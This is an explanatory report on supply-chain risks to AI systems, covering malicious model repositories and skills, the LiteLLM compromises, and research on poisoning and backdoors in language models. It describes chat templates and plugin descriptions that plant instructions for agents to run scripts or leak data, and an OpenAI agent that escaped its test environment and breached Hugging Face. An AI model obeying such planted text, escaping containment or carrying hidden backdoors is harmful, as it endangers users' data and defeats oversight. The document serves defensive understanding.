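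HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to download it and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and other credentials.

The page also looked popular, reaching first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 657 had usernames in one of two formats that looked machine-generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after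 HiddenLayer reported it.

Attackers can fake popularity on a much larger scale. In late November 2026, the security company JFrog found 3,501 fake Spaces (demonstration pages hosted on Hugging Face) that led visitors to GitHub projects advertising game cheats, and from there to malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the campaign's accounts gave one another's GitHub projects about 340,000 stars.

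Stars, likes and a polished model card are therefore weak evidence of who published a model. A link from the repository to OpenAI's website is no better, because anyone can link there. A link from OpenAI's website to *openai/privacy-filter* would be stronger evidence, because an impostor would have to break into the website to change it. Checking for such a link also makes sense for plugins such as agent skills, which malicious publishers can also disguise as somebody else's work.

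### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and these can do harm as soon as a program loads the file, before the model answers any questions. Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can include calls to ordinary Python functions, so a program that loads a pickle file without restrictions will run whatever commands its author put there.

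In 2024 JFrog found about 100 models with hidden actions on Hugging Face, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face – GitHub для ИИ*. Most looked like harmless demonstrations that the method worked, but the researchers considered 10 truly malicious. One model opened a connection that gave a remote party access to the user's computer.

Safetensors, a newer format, leaves out the instructions. A safetensors file holds tensors (tables of numbers) and a description of where each one begins and ends, so a program can load it without running any code from the file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors do not fill it exactly. This prevents an attacker from appending a program to the file.

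But a repository contains more than weights. The fake Privacy Filter's malware was in a separate script, so the format of the weights made no difference. A file format also cannot reveal a backdoor trained into the weights.

Attackers can also use the chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages into the exact text the model reads. Whoever writes the template can add text that the user never sees. Models in the safetensors format also have templates, stored in a separate file.

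Düzgün found attackers using templates in this way in GGUF files, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer. Programs that load these files typically run the template in a restricted environment where it cannot issue commands to the operating system, so the attackers relied on an AI agent or the user to run the commands instead. In three models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction to download and execute a script, addressed to any AI agent that could run commands on the computer. In two other models, the template made the model begin each answer with a command, in the hope that the user would copy and run it.

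Those two models also had a malicious program hidden at the end of their files. A GGUF file begins with a table listing where each tensor lies, and the usual software ignores anything after the last tensor, so the models worked normally. The command in their answers would extract the hidden program and start it.

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found these five malicious models, which he attributed to two actors. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads. He counts "victims" in his title, but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some people who downloaded a file may also never have run the command.

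Other publications have reported the scan without repeating it. In Hong Kong, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* reports that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when they had 2,807 downloads. The removal supports the finding that these models broke the hub's rules, but doesn't confirm that the other 3.27 million were safe. The tool Düzgün released and recommends for detecting such files is open source, so another team could test his results.

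Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan counted only models that were online that day, so it left out those the hub had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter. It could also detect only the kinds of tampering it was designed to find. And the rate per repository is a poor measure of the risk to a typical user, because some files are downloaded far more often than others.

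### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In the cases so far, the hub has simply delivered whatever the current owner of a name uploaded. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the hub itself. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the agent had escaped from its test environment.

The agent got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face runs its own software on datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two flaws in that software. One flaw let the agent read files on the processing machine, including secret access credentials, and the other let it run its own commands. This description comes from the summary of Hugging Face's more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident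 disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both flaws as ways to run code.

From there the agent moved into Hugging Face's internal network, its cloud accounts and the systems that hold its source code. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, spread over four and a half days. The breach shows that a hub can be attacked through the material it distributes. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security vendor, gave SC Media his opinion that software for processing datasets gets almost no security scrutiny.

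Users most needed to know whether the intruder had changed any of the models they download. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software), which it had "verified clean". The later summary was firmer about the models too. It said that the agent had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test it was taking, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

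These statements depend on what the investigators could see. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder could not have published one. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI, whose agent caused the breach, contributed to the later account, according to Fortune (2026). It had knowledge the investigation needed but also an interest in the outcome.

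Users who had saved a copy of the file, or only its hash, before 9 July could check some of this themselves by comparing what they saved with the hub's copy. The company that made Tern could make the same comparison with its own original. The hash shown on the hub would not be a reliable check, because an intruder might have replaced it along with the file.

Someone who first downloaded Tern in August would have nothing older to compare it with. They would need to get the correct hash from the company by another route, or a signature made with a key the company keeps off the hub. For an abandoned upload like the hobbyist's, perhaps nobody has kept a record.

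In its first disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but gave them no way to check the models. If an independent organisation had held a dated list of the models' hashes from before the breach, anyone could have tested the statement about public models. The list would not have shown outsiders what the agent had read or copied, because that evidence is in the hub's logs.

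### Pinning and its limits

The main defence against someone changing what a name delivers is pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a component. Each Hugging Face model is a Git repository, a folder whose saved versions are called commits. Git computes each commit's identifier from its files and history. The software firm can write that identifier into WardNote next to the model's name. If a stranger takes over "nightheron", the new repository will not contain that commit, and WardNote will fail with an error instead of loading the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning for this reason. A version label such as "main" does not give the same protection, because the owner can move it to a newer commit.

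The two malicious GGUF models with hidden programs show how much a pin can do. Their publisher uploaded them on 14 and 16 November 2026 and changed the templates on 26 November, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news report. A user who had pinned the first version would not have received the new template, so the model would never have suggested the command. But the malicious program was already at the end of the file. (黃 writes that the files were clean at first, which contradicts Düzgün's account.)

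Pinning therefore keeps the user on the version they first chose, even if that version is malicious. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malicious script every time. That script fetched its commands from an outside web page when it ran, and HiddenLayer notes that the attacker could change those commands without touching the repository. Pinning the commit would not have stopped the script's behavior from changing.

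A pin also covers only the component it names. An adapter, for instance, needs a base model, and its settings may identify that model only by name. If the firm pins the adapter but not the base model, a stranger could still replace the base model. Customers who choose a model from a cloud catalogue may be unable to pin a version, because the platform decides which one to fetch.

Pinning does not keep a model available. If the hobbyist deletes the account, the pinned commit disappears too, and WardNote stops working on any machine without a saved copy. Saraf and Balassiano advise organisations to check important models and then copy them to storage they control. But Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the hub's tool for duplicating a model merges its history into a single commit, so the old identifier will not lead to the new copy. When the firm copies the model, it should therefore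 record the source, the original commit and the hash of each file.

Finally, a pinned model does not receive corrections. If the hobbyist discovers that quantising damaged the way Tern-Med-Q4 reads drug doses and uploads a repaired version, WardNote will keep using the faulty version until someone at the firm reviews the repair and changes the pin.

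## Packages, plugins and tool servers that AI systems install

WardNote loads its model, Tern-Med-Q4, through a software library, sends requests through other packages and looks up doses with the DoseCheck plugin. Model weights in a safe file format can only produce outputs, but packages and plugins are designed to read files, run commands and contact other computers. A malicious package or plugin can do harm without exploiting any flaw, because the user has already given it permission to do these things.

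### What each component can do

A software package is a bundle of code that developers install from a registry, such as PyPI (the Python Package Index) or npm for JavaScript. The code runs inside the program that uses it, with the same access. If WardNote can read patients' letters and the password to the hospital's database, so can every package it loads. Some packages run even when no program loads them. Python reads files ending in *.pth* each time it starts, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, explains that such a file can execute code.

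An AI agent is a program in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, and it may also contain scripts. The agent reads the instructions when a task requires them, then follows them with whatever tools it has.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that provides tools to AI applications in a standard format. The application requests a list of the server's tools, which includes each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model uses the descriptions to select which tool to call. If the server runs on the user's computer, it normally has the user's permissions. If it runs elsewhere, it can't open the user's files directly, but it receives whatever the model sends and returns text that the model will read.

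A plugin's text can therefore be as dangerous as its code. Suppose the description of DoseCheck's lookup tool contained an instruction to include the patient's full letter with every request, "to check for interactions". The code might only look up doses and keep ordinary logs, so a scan would find no malware in it, but the plugin's developer would still collect the letters.

Skills carry the same risk with fewer limits. Unit 42 (2026) attributes the risk to the lack of isolation between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority. If an agent is logged in to its user's email, a malicious skill can instruct it to send messages from that account, and those messages look like any others to the email service. Such attacks won't always work, because models are trained to resist some harmful instructions. But an attacker can phrase the instruction as a routine part of the task, which gives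 the model little basis for distinguishing it from a legitimate one.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026 as a personal assistant. Its users connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps, and add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Attackers registered there as developers and uploaded skills in bulk, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026), so they did not need stolen accounts to publish.

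Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. He found 341 malicious skills (12%) and checked every finding himself. He attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical methods.

Most of these skills looked professional and had a section headed "Prerequisites", which told the user to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking address while it fetched a program from the attackers' server. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets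 and files.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. The campaign included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 supposed automatic updaters and 29 skills named similarly to ClawHub's command-line tool.

Three of the six skills outside the campaign hid malicious instructions in their own code. Two searched a betting market as advertised, but a command around line 180 of the working code gave the attacker control of the computer. The command ran during an ordinary search, so a reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed it. The third, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's file of secret settings to an outside address.

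Other firms got different results. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks, and Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. The figures depend heavily on the date of the scan because the marketplace was growing so fast. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count, but their share had fallen below 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

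These figures count skills, not installations, so they don't show how many people were harmed. One campaign can raise the share by uploading dozens of near-identical copies without reaching many more users. Koi and the other firms also sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise large numbers, although Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check them.

ClawHub responded by adding two automatic scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills that they flagged. Unit 42 studied the marketplace between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them. Screening probably stopped many crude copies of the first campaign, but a malicious skill can still pass if the scanners do not recognise it.

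### Changes after approval

A user who reads DoseCheck's code and instructions before installing it has reviewed only that version. The freelance developer could later sell the plugin, lose the account to a thief or add a feature that sends more data. If WardNote updates its plugins automatically, the new version will have the permissions the firm granted to the old one.

Pinning a hash prevents this for components that the firm downloads. It does not work for a remote MCP server, whose operator can change the program without sending the user a new file. The application can save the approved tool descriptions and ask for approval again if they change. This would reveal new instructions written for the model, but not that the server now stores the letters it receives.

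A software version tag, which is a label in a code repository, can be as easy to move to different code as the "main" label on a model. Developers who use Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua, often run it in automated builds and select a release by its tag. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used a stolen access token to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's build action to malicious code, according to Akamai (2026). Builds set to use an old version ran the malicious code instead.

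Until July 2026, PyPI let projects add new files to releases that were years old, so someone who stole a project's credentials could have poisoned a version that users had long trusted. PyPI now refuses new files for any release older than 14 days. Seth Larson of PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Package names invented by a model

Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist, because they generate plausible names without looking them up in a registry. If a model tends to invent the same name for the same kind of task, an attacker can give it such tasks, collect the invented names and register one. The next developer who follows the model's advice to install that package will install the attacker's.

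The lookalike skills on ClawHub depended on someone confusing two names. An invented name has no genuine counterpart for the developer to compare it with, and the developer has made no typing error. A coding agent with permission to install packages may install one under an invented name before anyone reads the name.

Registries can't easily review each new name by hand. PyPI gains about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Pinning doesn't help when the first version is already malicious. A developer can look for signs of an independent history, such as older releases and links from established projects, or let agents install only from a list of approved packages.

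### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages that nobody has reason to trust, but the attack on LiteLLM used an existing package that, by PyPI's count, people and automated systems install 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM, a Python library from BerriAI, lets an application switch between language models from different providers, so it often holds the user's access keys for all those providers.

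The attack began with Trivy. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Aqua said an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials during that time, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March, TeamPCP replaced Trivy's releases with malicious versions. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning a version, and the malicious scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes.

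On 24 March, the attackers used their access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that relays requests to model providers. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, also contained a *.pth* file, which made the malware run whenever Python started. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to a server that did not belong to the company, though its address contained "litellm".

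Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) gives 46 minutes, and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Its log also records the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone if either shorter figure were correct.

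The difference also affects the download count. Willison (2026) cites 46,996 downloads in *LiteLLM Hack*, but that figure covers only the 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 for the full period. Based on the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

Many of those who received the malware had probably never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch, the company whose researcher discovered the attack, found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly. Only 283 had version rules that would have excluded the malicious releases, and 1,671 set no version limit. A developer can protect their own application with a lock file, which lists exact package versions and hashes, but FutureSearch points out that it does not protect people who install the developer's library elsewhere. They get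 the latest version of each dependency that the library's published rules allow.

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The presence of a company's domain in the archive shows that data connected with the company leaked, but does not show that the attackers entered its systems.

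### Whether anyone could have noticed

PyPI lets projects publish packages with attestations, which are signed statements of the repository and automated workflow that produced a file. If a project always publishes attestations, a release without one is a warning sign. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not come from the project's workflow, so the absence of that workflow from their records should have been a warning.

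LiteLLM's users probably had no earlier attestations to compare against. The project was still publishing with a stored token in March and only later adopted the PyPI feature that supports attestations. After the attack, LiteLLM (2026) listed signed build provenance among the measures the project was adding. If earlier releases also lacked attestations, the malicious release would not have stood out for lacking them.

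The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) also reports that the two versions had no matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM normally publishes its source. Anyone could have noticed this, or downloaded the package and compared it with the source, as the Mozilla.ai article recommends. Inspecting only the GitHub code would not have revealed the malware, because that code was clean.

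Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware when a bug in it crashed his machine while he was working in the code editor Cursor. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests that without the bug the theft might have gone on for days or weeks. That is speculation, but the known facts do show that the mismatch was public for more than an hour before the first report reached PyPI.

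LiteLLM later compared the releases it had published between versions 1.78.0 and 1.82.6 with their source code and reported that all of them matched. The attack did not affect its official container image, because the image's build pinned its dependencies.

### How registries establish who a publisher is

An account name shows only that somebody registered it. To connect the name to an organisation, a registry can ask the publisher to prove control of a web domain, usually by placing a code on the website or in the domain's settings. It can also ask the publisher to log in through a code-hosting site, which proves control of an account there. Either check makes it harder for a stranger to publish as "openai", but doesn't involve examining the plugin. The proof also goes out of date if someone else takes over the domain or account.

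PyPI's Trusted Publishing ties a project to an automated workflow. It replaces the stored token that TeamPCP stole:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the hosting service, for example GitHub, vouches for its identity.
3. PyPI checks that identity against the owner's instructions and allows an upload with a token that soon expires.

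An expired token is useless to anyone who steals it. The owner can also require a person to approve each release, and PyPI can publish an attestation that identifies the workflow. LiteLLM adopted the system after it was attacked, as did Telnyx, another project that TeamPCP compromised that month. The system remains optional, and PyPI's report does not include the share of projects that use it.

Some signatures do not identify a publisher. The Atomic Stealer program that Koi analysed had an "ad hoc" signature, which needs no certificate from Apple and does not include a developer's name.

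### LiteLLM's second compromise

The Mozilla.ai article claims that Trusted Publishing removes this kind of attack entirely. Mozilla.ai offers a competing library, and the article says nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package through that library's publishing system. Seven months after the March attack, somebody used a compromised developer account to publish a malicious LiteLLM package.

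By October 2026 LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it used Trusted Publishing, signed its container images and normally let only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, publish releases. That week, the team had temporarily loosened this restriction so that two engineers could release daily fixes.

The attacker had access tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. They used the first account, which belonged to an owner of the organisation, to switch off the protection on the code and change the release workflow. They approved the release with the second account and deleted the workflow's logs with the third. The changed workflow took its source from *Berri-AI/litellm* instead of the real repository, *BerriAI/litellm*. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

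The upload came from the workflow that the project had registered, so PyPI had little reason to refuse it. The requirement for a second person's approval also failed because one attacker controlled both accounts. The signatures were genuine, so a user who checked only their validity would have accepted the malware.

The container image's build records were more useful than the signature. Help Net Security reports that they listed the lookalike repository as the source. Software that accepted only images built from *BerriAI/litellm* could have rejected this one automatically. The repository names differed by a single hyphen, so a person reading the records might well have missed it.

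LiteLLM initially believed that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal system reachable from the internet. It said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM then logged. Two days later, LiteLLM published a fuller investigation and warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete. This explanation is therefore less certain than the fact that the pipeline published the malware.

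The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This "cooldown" would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. It only helps if somebody detects the malware during the delay. Automated scanners and researchers examine new uploads, but the March attack came to light because McMahon's computer had installed the package within hours of its release.

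## How one untraced component affects everything built on it

The malicious LiteLLM releases contained code that investigators could read and compare with the project's source. Tampering with a model's training slightly changes its weights but leaves no such code to inspect. Models built on those weights may inherit the harm along with the useful abilities. If their model cards do not name the parent model, people who later discover the problem will not know which other models to check.

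### Why inspection cannot replace a record of origin

A buyer without that record could instead try to inspect the training data or the model. How well this works depends partly on how much an attacker has to change. Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the model misbehaves. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

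In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

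The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training set. The attack worked on that model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

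Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether subtler behaviour would need more examples. When they continued training another model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that success in planting hidden preferences depended on the share of poisoned examples, so the absolute number does not always matter most.

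The non-profit behind Commonpage would have trouble finding a few hundred bad documents in a crawl of the web. Even if it found them all, someone could still tamper with the model later.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some such tampering is impossible to detect in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In one construction, the attacker adds a digital signature check to the model, so that it gives the answer the attacker wants whenever the input carries a valid signature. Testers who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, and signatures are hard to forge, which is also why buyers can trust signed files.

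Their other construction works even against an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to one method of building classifiers, in which the trainer draws some of the model's numbers at random and fits only the rest to the data. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random draws. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Companies do not train language models this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. But it means that no inspection, however thorough, can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

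### What an attacker can hide by poisoning data

An attacker who can only poison data has less power to hide a backdoor, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has shown. Let *V* be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so that *V*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker conveys *V* to the model only through a set *S* of examples labelled according to the rule. If the attack works, the trained model recognises new triggers, and wrongly classifies at most a small fraction ε of inputs. In that case the training procedure has learned *V* from examples. A defender who holds as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain

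*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*),

where *B* reads off whether the backdoor fires. This *h* also disagrees with *V* on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the defender has reconstructed the rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's own training would have failed too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

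The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which someone who does not suspect a backdoor would not have. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof does not cover detection. It also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness in training.

In the running example, a stranger who poisons Commonpage can therefore plant only a rule that a well-equipped defender could reconstruct. Anyone who trains Tern or alters its weights, from the company to the hobbyist, might in principle hide a rule permanently. The hospital cannot tell which of these people to worry about by inspecting the weights, so it needs a record of who handled them.

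### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data can also fail because a dataset can carry a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers.
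2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student model, made from the same base model as the teacher, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues held that the effect requires a shared base model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student can predict the teacher's numbers better if it learns the same shift. The shift improves these predictions less reliably when the models come from different families. On this account, developers who know that two models share a base know to be careful about training one on the other's output.

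Other researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. The paper concluded that the effect is fragile and arises from LoRA, a common way of training an adapter. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights, and medium-sized adapters transmitted it best.

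Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about size. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, separately for each adapter size, and found that the smallest adapters transmitted the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. They also saw weak transfer between different base models, so sharing a base makes the effect much stronger but may not be necessary.

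*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect even in a small model, with 160 million weights. But it has so far worked best for simple preferences. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

Ordinary sentences, like numbers, can transmit a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases by a teacher model that was biased toward a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19.1 percentage points, and by about as much when the texts contradicted the preference. Filtering such data by content would not help much, but the paper suggests that people might still prevent the transfer by tracking which model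 wrote the data and testing that model directly.

Draganov and colleagues transferred hidden preferences between model families through short answers to everyday questions. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped this, although audits of the finished models sometimes revealed it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preferences in those answers, which human readers and language models could often identify. If so, the preferences passed between families partly through the meaning of the text, and a shared base model could still be important when the training data is lists of numbers.

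### What survives when someone changes the model

Suppose Tern has a backdoor. The university's fine-tuning and the hobbyist's quantising both change its weights, and either might accidentally remove the harmful behaviour.

Fine-tuning often weakens a simple backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuned them twice on clean data. The first round used the same task as the backdoor, and the second used programming and mathematics problems. Backdoors with ordinary triggers kept less than 30% of their original success rate, while those designed to last kept 99% to 100%.

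Mixing examples of the old task into fine-tuning, a common precaution against forgetting, made the lasting kind of backdoor harder to remove. Fine-tuning one model on new tasks alone reduced the backdoor's success rate to 67% and made the model worse at its old task. Adding clean examples of the old task restored the model's performance on it, but the backdoor then worked every time. Larger models may behave differently.

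The university could test how well Tern-Med does its job and still miss an inherited backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), an attack that made a model reveal its confidential instructions still succeeded about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to classify news. The backdoored model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

Models can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a public base model can also work on models fine-tuned from it. Attackers can therefore practise on Tern before they try Tern-Med. A public record of Tern-Med's parent would help them choose which model to practise on, but defenders could also use it to identify which known weaknesses to test for.

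Quantising can activate a defect as well as preserve one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass its tests at full precision and misbehave after compression. One translation model made no measured errors in distinguishing friends from foes before quantising, but swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases afterwards. The result varied with the quantising method and the model's design, so an attacker could not rely on it working against every user. In the running example, the university could test Tern-Med thoroughly and find nothing, and the harm would appear only in the hobbyist's quantised copy, even if the hobbyist did nothing wrong.

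There is less evidence about merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies models whose unsafe behaviour stays dormant until someone merges them with another model. It also reports that light fine-tuning left the attack almost inactive in one such model, with a success rate of 0.83%. Quantising the model to eight bits raised the rate to 91.67% with the trigger and 72.50% without it. Quantisation had damaged the model's general safety, so much of the harm did not depend on the trigger.

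In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's answers without copying its weights. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors do not reliably pass to the student, though those built to transfer can. The outcome also depends on the prompts used for distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained the letters "tq", then distilled each into a student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

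The students refused 16% to 97% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model family and where the trigger appeared. The 16% came from Qwen students, which refused about as often when requests contained other meaningless letters instead, so the backdoor had not really passed to them.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end of the request, Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor and refused 87% to 93% of the time. Only the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher to learn it. An investigator who traced the backdoor in a distilled Llama student to its teacher might therefore blame the wrong component, because Llama could learn it without one. A useful record has to include the data used in distillation as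 well as the teacher.

### The chance that at least one component is bad

A small risk in each component can become a considerable risk for the whole system. Suppose that WardNote contains *n* components and that someone has compromised each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

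For *p* = 1% and *n* = 30, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Other values show how fast it grows:

| Risk per component | 10 components | 30 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

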